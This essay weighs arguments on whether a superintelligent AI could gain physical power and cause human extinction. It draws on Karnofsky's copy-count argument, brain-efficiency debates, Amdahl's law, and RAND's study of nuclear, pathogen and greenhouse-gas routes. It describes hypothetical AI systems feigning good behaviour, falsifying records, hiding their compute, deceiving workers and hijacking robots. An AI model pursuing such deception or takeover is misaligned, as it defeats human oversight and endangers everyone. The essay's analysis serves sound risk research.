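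### Danger by number alone

Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems no cleverer than people could still defeat humanity because there would be so many of them. He imagines a system that can do whatever a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training it takes a vast amount of computing, and the chips are still there when the training ends. With his figures:

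```
10^30 FLOP to train / 10^14 FLOP/s to run one copy = 10^16 seconds
10^16 seconds                                      = about 300 million years
```

The computing power used to create the system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google, over 100 times the American armed forces, and around 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, and research how to run more copies on each chip. Karnofsky compares them to a large and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

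The figure of 300 million copies depends heavily on the assumption that training takes 10^30 FLOP. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* agrees that training takes several orders of magnitude more computing than running one copy, but 10^30 FLOP is about 100,000 times what Cannell thinks GPT-4 used. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he expects human-level training to take between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. If training takes 10^26 FLOP and each copy runs on 10^15 FLOP/s, the same division gives about 3,200 copies for a year. If training takes less computing, the system would arrive sooner but start with fewer copies.

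But its owner could also run copies on chips that weren't used for training. A company with a site like Colossus 2 could run 1.4 million copies, however small the training run had been. Karnofsky's 300 million would need about 23 such sites, though a single site could have that much computing in a little over two and a half years if the record for one site kept doubling every seven months. Other forecasts fall between these numbers. *Counting AGIs* quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who expected 3 million copies of GPT-5 to run in parallel and 30 million of GPT-6. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, who thought 100 million human-equivalents plausible once AI reached the human level.

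Karnofsky concedes that people's ability to switch off servers would make things harder for the AI systems. He suggests that they could behave well while people, for profit, put more and more of them to work, and meanwhile use human allies or falsified records to secure servers of their own. He adds that a huge population might fit in a small space, perhaps underground. But his 300 million copies would draw about 20 gigawatts on present hardware, as much as 25 cities the size of San Diego, and all of that power would become heat, which would make them hard to hide. A few thousand copies would be far easier to hide. A large population would mostly have to run in the open, in data centres where people believed the copies were working for them.

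The number of copies also matters little if they don't act together. Karnofsky assumes that they do, and uses this to dismiss the objection that AI systems held by rival companies and governments would keep each other in check. He says little on Cold Takes about how they would coordinate, except that they could open email accounts and write to each other. His scenario requires something close to sticking to a secret plan for months, across rival companies, while people search for signs of it, which is much harder than exchanging messages.

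### Landauer's limit

If the number of minds depends on power, it matters how little energy a computation can use. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost. A memory cell that might hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves one. The laws of physics don't let the difference simply vanish, so the surroundings have to take it up as heat:

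```
E = k x T x ln 2

k = Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 x 10^-23 joules per kelvin
T = temperature, about 300 kelvin in a warm room
E = about 3 x 10^-21 joules for each erased bit
```

Today's chips use far more energy than the theoretical minimum. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation, enough to erase about 240 million bits at the minimum energy per bit. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it uses enough energy per operation to erase about 7 million bits. An operation does erase more than one bit, but multiplying two 8-bit numbers need not erase more than 16 bits.

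Carlsmith used Landauer's limit to check his other estimates. At 20 watts, it allows about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second, or roughly 10^21 operations on 8-bit numbers. That falls to about 10^19 operations if the multiplier circuits follow present-day designs. He thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more operations than the limit allows, but he doesn't consider this bound conclusive, because the brain need not work by anything like FLOPs.

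The limit applies only to erasing bits, and a computer could in theory do almost any computation while erasing very few. This approach, called *reversible computing*, keeps enough information to run each step backwards and recovers most of the energy. Michael Frank, one of the few engineers who work on it, estimated in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) that the field had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for ordinary computing.

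### How much better than a brain a machine could be

Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. He reasons that a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of fibre before it can fire again. Cannell quotes the passage in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* and calls it badly wrong. He thinks the brain is within a factor of about ten of the best efficiency achievable by a machine of its size doing the same job.

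Cannell estimates the minimum energy the brain needs by adding up its parts, in electronvolts. One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, so Landauer's minimum is about 0.02 electronvolts. Cannell says a switch is wrong half the time at that energy and about once in a hundred at 0.1 electronvolts, and that reliable switching takes about 1. A synapse has a harder task than a switch because it multiplies the incoming signal by the strength of the connection. Doing this to 8-bit precision with a noisy flow of charged particles takes about 100,000 particles and several thousand electronvolts. Over all the brain's synapses, that comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt. He adds as much as 1 watt more for sending signals along the brain's wiring, at roughly one electronvolt per bit for every nanometre. By his count, the brain actually uses about 10 watts.

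*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by DaemonicSigil, replies that physics requires almost none of this energy. Holding a bit steady may take a full electronvolt, but a machine can recover most of that when it erases the bit. Nor does a machine have to multiply with a noisy flow of particles, since the minimum energy needed to multiply two 8-bit numbers digitally is under 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit doesn't erase it and need not use any energy, just as a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using power.

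Cannell answered that recovering the energy is reversible computing, and that he had only meant conventional machines, which don't recover it. When another reader objected that he kept leaving out this qualification, he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". That settles the argument about thermodynamics in DaemonicSigil's favour. Two physicists had already told Open Philanthropy much the same. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit, and in *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expected the machinery that sends a single bit down a nerve fibre to be very far from it.

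The engineering question is still open. Cannell has some evidence for his limits, because his simple model of wires gives about 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules) to move a bit one millimetre, which fits ordinary chips well. In the discussion under *Brain Efficiency*, a reader tested the model against office network cable, which carries ten billion bits a second over 100 metres on 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, below even the 10 that Cannell allows for wires at very low voltage with elaborate error correction. The example suggests that his minimum depends on how the wire is built, although a thick cable differs from a wire inside a chip.

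Brains may well have less room for improvement than machines do. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that human nerve fibres may already be at or near their physical limit, in which case brains can't gain much by shrinking their parts. Machines don't need nerve fibres, so they needn't share this limit. We also can't infer much about what a superintelligence could do with reversible computing from the small sum spent on it.

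Another criticism is that Cannell compares the brain with hardware that performs the same operations, though nobody has shown that thinking requires them. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* notes that Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms, and did not treat it as a measure of how efficiently the brain computes. One reader objected that Cannell's comparison makes the brain perfectly efficient by definition, because simulating a brain takes one brain. Cannell replies that evolution reached similar designs several times and AI researchers later rediscovered them, so a radically more efficient method probably doesn't exist. This is fair evidence about methods that are easy to find, but weaker evidence about those a superintelligence might find.

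### What each answer would mean

If Cannell is right, chips can improve until they are about as efficient as a brain, and then progress nearly stops. A gigawatt that runs 1.5 million brain-equivalents today could eventually run about 50 million, and running more than that would need more power. If a machine could be half a million times as efficient as the brain, each brain-equivalent would need 40 microwatts, and the same gigawatt could run 25 trillion of them.

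Premise 3 doesn't require even the smaller number. Several of Cannell's critics made this point by comparing birds with aeroplanes. A bird flies further per calorie, but an aeroplane burns far more fuel and carries hundreds of people across an ocean. Likewise, a machine with a factory's worth of electricity doesn't have to be efficient. A commenter in *USD250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* thought the argument would be unchanged even if an artificial mind used 1,000 times as much power as a brain. Such a mind would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs two dollars an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Cannell agreed that a 100-fold or 1,000-fold gap is no barrier, while a billion-fold gap would be.

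His argument does bear on how suddenly the number of copies could rise. He was arguing against the idea that an AI system might become vastly more capable within days on the hardware it already had. One of his reasons was that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, which together could do about 10^26 FLOP in a day, the upper end of what he thought it took to train a single human-level system. His figure for the world's computing capacity is now out of date, since Colossus 2 alone could do as much in about twenty hours. The other part of his case has held up better, because new chips take months or years to design and manufacture, and someone has to find the electricity for them.

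This is also true on Yudkowsky's view. Even if physics allows a mind that runs on 40 microwatts, no existing chip is close to that efficient, and a system that had worked out how to design one would still need a factory to build it.

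## What faster thinking cannot speed up

Having to wait for a factory illustrates a general objection to premise 4. Gaining power over the physical world requires running experiments, getting materials and usually winning other people's cooperation, and faster thinking doesn't speed up any of these. A bacterial culture that takes a night to grow still takes a night if the scientist waiting for it thinks at 200 times human speed.

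### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out the arithmetic in the 1960s, for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. Let f be the share of a project's time that nothing can shorten, and let everything else go s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by:

```
S = 1 / (f + (1 - f)/s)
```

Suppose a project takes ten years, and one of those years is spent waiting for things that faster thinking cannot speed up, so f is 0.1. At 200 times human speed, the other nine years shrink to 16 days, and the project takes a little over a year. If thinking took no time, the project would still take a year, so faster thinking can speed it up at most tenfold.

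| Share of time spent waiting (f) | Thinking 200 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 9.6 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1% | 67 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 167 | 909 | 1,000 |

If waiting takes up at least a tenth of the time, it hardly matters whether a superintelligence thinks 200 or 10,000 times faster than people. The difference matters only when waiting falls to about one percent.

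In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies the law to science. In his example, AI does 40 percent of the work 90 times faster, but the whole project goes only about 65 percent faster. He admits that the shares could change once AI passes some threshold of ability. This is the main weakness of the objection, because f describes how people now organise a project, and organising it differently could make f smaller. Nobody has measured f for the projects that matter most here, such as designing robots that can run a mine without people. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how small f could get. The view at one extreme is that a good enough mind would hardly need experiments.

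### Physics from a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the case for pure thought. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second. After a month and a half, people have about four million bits, which seem to encode a picture of a world with five dimensions. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals. After the third picture, physicists make major revisions to their theory of how objects in that world move. The fourth adds little, and the later ones look much as the theory predicts.

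Yudkowsky argues that people, Einstein included, make very poor use of what they see. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. He accepts that data has a limit, since one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But that limit is high, because thirty perfectly informative bits could pick out one possibility from a billion. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would never come close to the limit.

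A computational physicist replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the frames don't contain the necessary information. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move together. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the attraction between them is about 3 × 10^-12 newtons. In ten seconds it would move each apple about a billionth of a metre. (The physicist's own figure for this is about ten times too small, but the argument still holds.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. To measure the attraction, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

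Without such an experiment, a viewer could explain the fall just as well by supposing that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, or that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is even harder. One of the classic tests was a discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit. More frames of the apple wouldn't help much, because they mostly repeat the first few. The physicist illustrated the post with an image of an apple and one of grass, and revealed near the end that both were computer graphics made with software that contained neither theory of gravity.

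One commenter defended Yudkowsky by arguing that a preference for simple theories needn't favour Newton. The equation for general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's law, though it is much harder to compute, and both predict the same fall. A mind that had already explored the mathematics would therefore consider both. This is enough to defend Yudkowsky's literal claim, which was only that general relativity would be under consideration. But a system trying to build something would still need to know which of the many theories that fit the data is true.

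Machines of the time also provided little evidence for the claim. When somebody cited a program that had found conservation laws in experimental data, Yudkowsky himself replied, in the discussion under *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, that it didn't support him. He called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" because the programmers had told it what kind of law to look for, in a situation where such laws were easy to find.

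The story also depends on an enormous advantage in speed. The people in it take over the senders' world in three of the senders' days. Those days last half a billion years for the people in the story, so they live about 60 billion times faster than the senders. At 10,000 times human speed, three days would allow 82 years of thought, and at 200 times, about 20 months.

### Calculating instead of testing

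A superintelligence could read the laws of physics in a textbook. But it would also need to know how a particular new material or machine will behave, and working that out from the laws may require an impossibly long calculation.

The Schrödinger equation, for example, describes how the electrons in a material behave. One unit of table salt has 28 electrons. If a computer allows each electron ten positions in each of three directions, an exact description of their joint state needs 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations instead, but these also become slow as the number of electrons grows. The time one common method takes grows as the cube of that number, and the time a more accurate method takes grows as the fourth power. If the first takes a minute for 100 electrons and the second takes 100 minutes, then for 10,000 electrons the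 first would take about two years and the second about 19,000 years. A computer 10,000 times as powerful would let the more accurate method handle only ten times as many electrons in the same time.

However, engineers rarely need an exact answer, and sometimes there is an unexpected shortcut. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts the shapes of proteins without solving the Schrödinger equation for them. It learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over five decades. AlphaFold is good evidence that a clever method can replace an infeasible calculation, but the method depended on those experiments. A superintelligence would probably find more such shortcuts, though nobody can say in advance for which problems. It could not use a shortcut to learn facts that its data doesn't reflect at all, such as which impurities are in a particular lump of silicon.

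### Chaos and control

In a *chaotic* system, tiny differences at the start grow until they determine the outcome. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example with three round bumpers on a frictionless table, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and at least L = 5 centimetres from the next. Two balls on very slightly different paths hit the curved bumper at different angles, so they move apart on the way to the next one. Each bounce widens the gap by a factor of at least 2L/R, or 5:

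```
gap after N bounces >= gap at the start x 5^N
10^-10 metres x 5^12 = 0.024 metres
```

If two balls start an atom's width apart, the gap between them after twelve bounces is wider than the radius of a bumper, so one could hit the next bumper squarely while the other missed it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from determining a ball's position and speed much more precisely than that, so no intelligence can predict the game further ahead. Even before that limit is reached, measuring the ball's position a million times more precisely extends the prediction by fewer than nine bounces.

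Heninger explains that some people are still very good at pinball because they catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that returns it to them, which keeps it away from the bumpers. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* thinks a capable planner would likewise choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. Some features of a chaotic system also stay predictable. *The Power of Intelligence* gives the example of statistics, which can be reliable for simple chaotic systems even when individual outcomes are unknowable.

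*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that if chaos made planning impossible, people couldn't plan either. To use chaos as an argument against a superintelligence in particular, a critic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities there are, which few who expect further scientific progress believe. The essay adds that control can replace prediction. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

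Speed of thought helps with this kind of control. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI quoted the essayist Gwern Branwen, who observed that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. The superheated gas in an experimental fusion reactor would escape in milliseconds if left alone, but fairly simple control systems contain it by reacting quickly. Chaos is therefore a good reason to doubt that a machine could foresee a war or an election move by move, but it casts little doubt on premise 4, because engineers design mines and factories to behave predictably.

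### What intelligence has to work with

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence would help with a given task. He borrows the idea from economics. An air force with many pilots and few planes, for example, gains little by hiring another pilot. He lists five things that could hold back a very intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints from laws and people, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, he writes, already have more theories than they can test, and might do little better as superintelligences until they had a bigger accelerator.

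His essay is about the benefits of AI, and he applies the list mainly to biology. He imagines millions of copies of a system that thinks 10 to 100 times faster than people and outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He guesses that they would make the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain from almost unlimited thought means f is about a tenth.

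Amodei, though, thinks of the delay as a minimum number of years rather than a fixed share. He is open to a thousand years of progress in ten, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, even though both are hundredfold gains. His reason is that experiments and new equipment take a certain amount of time and a certain number of rounds, but many projects can go through those rounds at the same time, so adding projects doesn't raise the minimum. This means a superintelligence might produce very little new technology for a year or two and then a great deal at once.

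People would also constrain a misaligned system differently. Amodei points out that medical research is slow partly because drugs often have benefits so small that only large trials can detect them, and partly because of bureaucracy. A system indifferent to human welfare would have no reason of its own to run safety trials, so estimates based on medicine probably overstate the delays it would face. But it would still need access to equipment that people own.

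The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasise that access most. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they divide intelligence into *capability*, what a system can do, and *power*, its ability to change the world. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the power, and human work to consist increasingly of controlling AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, says they expect slow change because inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them are separate steps, each with its own pace. Kapoor made a similar argument on a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and pointed to the continuing demand for radiologists.

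There is good evidence for slow adoption. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* cites a survey of executives in which about 90 percent of firms reported no measurable effect of AI on their productivity over three years. Computers also disappointed in the 1980s, and the gains arrived only in the late 1990s, after firms had reorganised. But these are delays in spreading a technology through a whole economy. A misaligned superintelligence would need only enough laboratories and factories to make the next ones, and it wouldn't have to persuade every hospital to change its routines. Narayanan and Kapoor also regard superintelligence, as usually described, as incoherent, which is an objection to premise 1. Their point about premise 4 is that somebody has to give the system its first access to machinery, and can refuse.

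### Ways to shorten the wait

Kraus writes that Yudkowsky and Soares have four answers to the claim that the need for experiments would hold a superintelligence back. They say it could run simulations, learn more from existing data, build with enough margin for error that remaining doubts don't matter, and use its first experiments to make faster laboratories.

Choosing experiments better can save the most time. Suppose one of 1,024 possible ingredients spoils a chemical process, and each test takes a day. Testing the ingredients one by one takes about 512 days on average. Testing half of them together, then half of the remaining suspects, and so on, takes ten days. With 1,024 sets of equipment, all the tests fit into a single day. Real problems are seldom this simple, because ingredients interact and a test can give the wrong answer. Running all the tests at once also takes a hundred times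 more equipment than most laboratories have, and the system would first have to acquire it.

People may have missed a good deal in existing data. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses. Biologists knew of it from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He estimates that one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill limits the rate more than waiting does. In the discussion under *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader asked why this should apply only to biology. New instruments could overcome a shortage of data in other fields too.

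Engineers have long built in a margin for error. A builder who isn't sure how strong the local steel is can use twice as much and skip some of the tests, though the bridge will be heavier. This works well for bridges and power lines, but badly for rockets, where extra weight can defeat the purpose, and for anything that fails in a way nobody thought of.

Kraus accepts that these methods could yield very large speed-ups, but doubts that they would make it easy to invent something like microscopic factories, especially for a system only moderately better than people. The physicist who wrote about the apple similarly expects that an AI given the same experiments would find the laws of physics far faster than people did, but that it would not find them without any experiments. The replies make a small f believable for many projects, but don't support an f of zero.

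### Research with AI in 2025 and 2026

AI can write software quickly because there is almost nothing to wait for. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler in about two weeks for roughly $20,000. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a chip can run, and this one had 100,000 lines of code and could compile Linux, a large operating system. The copies had an unusual advantage because they could check their results against a good existing compiler immediately, as often as needed.

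Mathematical proofs can be checked just as quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Judging the value of such results can take longer. A year earlier, an OpenAI executive had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, pointed out that the model had found solutions that other people had already published.

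Credit for a biology result was also disputed. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the years of laboratory work that would count as waiting under Amdahl's law were already over, and the result is little evidence of how fast Claude could have made the discovery alone.

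AI research is a useful test for premise 4, because it happens almost entirely on computers but still has to wait for training runs. Anthropic rated Claude as "leading" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, but found no sustained doubling of its research pace. Amdahl's law makes this unsurprising. Even if the 26 percent had taken no time and the rest had gone at its old speed, the research would have sped up by a factor of only 1.35. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, and Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, so the calculation is rough.

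Poor judgement can also hold research back. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Poor judgement therefore limits the systems of 2026, but this hardly counts against a superintelligence, which by definition would judge research better than those authors.

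Faster work at one stage may even slow another. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), in *Science*, reports that publishers now need more human effort to check papers written with AI, which makes publishing slower and more expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, argue that science can produce many more papers without making more progress. These are serious problems for universities and journals, but an AI system that did its own research and trusted its own checks could largely avoid them.

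Automated laboratories provide some direct evidence that machines can shorten the physical part of research. In 2025, Milad Abolhassani's group at North Carolina State University reported a chemistry laboratory that collected at least ten times as much data as earlier automated ones. The older systems sat idle until each reaction finished, while the new one kept changing the mixture as it flowed through a tube and took a reading every half second. The reactions themselves went no faster, so the whole gain came from removing waste in the earlier procedure. We don't know how much similar waste there is in other fields, and a tenfold increase in data needn't mean a tenfold increase in discoveries.

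### From software to machines

Success in software and mathematics should carry over well to engineering work done on a computer, such as drawing up designs, writing control software, planning a production line and simulating parts whose physics people already understand. It carries over much less well to anything that somebody has to build and try out, because a failed prototype may delay the work by weeks and require new parts, compared with a delay of a few seconds for a failed program.

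Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, expect the returns from AI to differ between biology, which is rich in data, and physics, which has few unexplained observations to work on. They also find that AI design tools, such as AlphaFold, are strong, while AI's help in choosing which questions to ask is subtler. Premise 4 is mostly about design. Mines, power plants and robots need little new fundamental physics, so a shortage of data from particle accelerators wouldn't delay them.

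Suppose people would need ten years to develop a robot that could maintain a power station, with eight years for design and programming and two for building and testing prototypes. At 200 times human speed, the eight years become 15 days, and the project takes about two years. If better-chosen tests and several prototypes at once cut the two years to six months, the system would finish nearly twenty times faster than people would. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why physical work soon takes up most of the remaining time. They leave out the time needed to build factories that could make such robots in quantity. During those six months, the system would still depend on people for electricity and, unless it had its own workshop, for parts.

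## Whether weapons that already exist could kill everyone

A superintelligence that still depended on people for electricity and parts might not have to build weapons, because people have already built so many. Nine countries together own more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and many laboratories study dangerous germs. If these were enough to kill everyone, the argument would not need premise 5, and premise 4 would matter much less.

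In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study for the American think tank RAND, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined how an AI system might use nuclear weapons, germs or climate change to kill everyone. As Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis, asking only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

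They counted only the death of every human as extinction. An earlier RAND assessment (2024), which included asteroids and supervolcanoes, covered global catastrophes as well as threats to human existence. But Vermeer wanted to take the claim of extinction literally, and some of the people who make it do mean it that way. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares said he was talking about "the last human drawing the last breath". Others use "doom" more loosely, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

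One convincing scenario would refute the RAND hypothesis. Three unconvincing ones couldn't prove it, because there might be a fourth.

### Warheads, germs and greenhouse gases

The study found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. An AI could cause a nuclear war if a government gave it a part in launch decisions, if it deceived the people who make them, or if it broke into the controls. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the researchers thought strict safeguards prevent this "at present", but that giving AI a part in launch decisions could change that. A superintelligence might also get past the safeguards, so the more important question is what would happen if every warhead exploded.

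Vermeer argues that there are too few nuclear warheads to kill everyone. If they were spread evenly over all the land outside Antarctica, each would have to cover about 11,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Jamaica. The stockpile also couldn't make all the world's farmland radioactive. Burning cities could cause a *nuclear winter*, in which smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail, but even the worst case would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did.

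The comparison with the asteroid is weaker than it sounds, since a smaller disaster could still kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on the subject, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humanity if they had happened today. A better reason to expect survivors is that extinction would require food to run out everywhere, including on islands that normally export most of what they grow, and to stay scarce until the last stores were gone.

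Germs looked more dangerous. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that the researchers could not determine whether germs were a likely cause of extinction, but could not rule them out. Vermeer went a little further in Scientific American, calling a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. He thinks engineered germs could probably kill nearly everyone they infected and spread quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off once they saw what was happening, because the AI would have to kill them some other way.

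Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that making such a virus would be so easy. He told Scripps News that it would be like building a Lego model without instructions, and that if it were straightforward, designing drugs would be easy too. A superintelligence might need far fewer attempts than a person, but it would still need to run experiments. It could hardly confirm that a germ kills 99.99 percent of people rather than 99.9 percent without observing thousands of cases, and someone would probably notice before it had observed that many.

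In the third case, carbon dioxide alone would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles as the rest of the planet heated up. But industry can make much more powerful greenhouse gases, which stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes, less than the weight of plastic made in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth cool enough to live. He and his co-authors called this a "true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, though they were unclear about what AI would contribute.

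However, these gases are hardly a weapon that already exists, because somebody would have to produce them on roughly the scale of the plastics industry while hiding the purpose from the workers and the gas from the scientists who monitor the atmosphere. The system would have to either deceive a very large number of people or have factories that run without them, which is premise 4 again.

### From 99 percent to everyone

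Killing nearly everyone and killing everyone are different problems, because each further step towards zero leaves people who are harder to find. With a world population of 8.3 billion, the numbers are:

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 83 million |
| 99.9% | 8.3 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.999% | 83,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 |
| 99.99999% | 830 |

In the first row, about as many people survive as live in Germany. Vermeer thinks that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so an attack would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of people to prevent that. The world's population is nearly ten orders of magnitude greater than one person, and killing 99 percent of people reduces it by only two orders of magnitude.

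For a disease, the number of survivors depends on how many people it reaches as well as how many of those it kills:

```
survivors = population x (1 - share infected x share of infected who die)

8.3 billion x (1 - 0.99 x 0.9999) = 84 million
8.3 billion x (1 - 0.99 x 1)      = 83 million
```

If one person in a hundred never catches the disease, making it perfectly lethal hardly changes the number of survivors, because nearly all of them are people who were never infected. Some would already have been isolated, such as the inhabitants of remote islands. Many more would have isolated themselves in response to the news, which would lower the share of people infected.

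An attacker could also use several methods, as the RAND report acknowledges. If each attack killed 99 percent of the people still alive, two would leave 830,000 people and five would leave fewer than one. But this calculation assumes that people who survive one attack are no more likely than anyone else to survive the next. Most survivors of a first plague would have been saved by distance or caution, which would also protect them from a second. Using different kinds of attack avoids some of this problem. The report suggests that a disease might not have to kill more than 99 percent of people if nuclear strikes followed on the places where survivors had gathered, but scattered survivors would remain.

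However, The Sociable quotes the authors' warning that extinction could still follow even if enough people survived at first, because a much smaller population without a working society would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. How much this matters depends on where the survivors are. A few thousand people on one island with farms and a hospital would have far better prospects than the same number in bands of twenty that never meet. Recovery would also be slow, so a hostile system that was still running would have centuries to find them. Even if the population grew by one percent a year, very fast by the standards of most of history, 5,000 people would need more than 1,400 years to become eight billion.

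### Four things the system would need

The RAND authors concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction by any of these means:

1. The objective of killing everyone.
2. Control over the physical systems involved, such as the means to launch missiles or make chemicals.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. The ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

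They thought a system missing any of the four would fail, but they found it plausible that somebody could build one with all four, perhaps even unintentionally.

They added that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. This is reasonable for the three methods, since someone would have to hunt down the survivors of a war or plague, and someone would have to hide the production of the gases. It doesn't cover death as a side effect of industry, which requires no objective concerning people. The first item on the list is therefore a requirement only for killing with weapons, and doesn't affect premises 5 and 6.

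Most sceptics object to the second and third items. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, a professor argues, as Kraus does, that intelligence is not power. He says a superintelligence that wanted to cover the planet with paperclip factories would need planning permission, opponents would take it to court, and activists would block the bulldozers. This describes well what happens when a company builds something in the open, but it applies less well to a system that hides its purpose, and hardly at all to one that no court can compel.

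The fourth item matters most to the overall argument because it applies even to a system whose aims don't depend on its own survival, which had seemed to be an exception to premise 4. After a plague or a war, such a system would still have to find the survivors, so it would need to keep running after society had collapsed, even if its aims didn't require it to survive once everyone was dead.

Robots might eventually meet that requirement. A separate RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from being controlled by a hostile AI system. Hijacked robots could do great damage, but a delivery robot can't repair a transformer or make a new chip. To survive without people, a system needs machines that can do all the necessary work and build their own replacements.

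### If the system were in no hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival, thinks the RAND authors analysed the wrong event. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that they gave no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods they could think of. It also objects that they asked how hard it would be to kill everyone, although those who seize power seldom do so by killing all their subjects, and instead break resistance first, after which they can do what they like.

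The Observatory gives the example of the Netherlands in 1940. The country of nine million surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one death for every 8,000 people in the country. An AI system with that kind of control over the whole world could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

The example illustrates how few people a conqueror with an army may have to kill, but not how software would get an army. German troops had already invaded by then, and soldiers and police enforced the occupation. The Observatory suggests that a system could manipulate what people believe through the media, or steal money from banks and pay people to work for it. Either could win it many helpers, but they might stop helping once they understood the plan.

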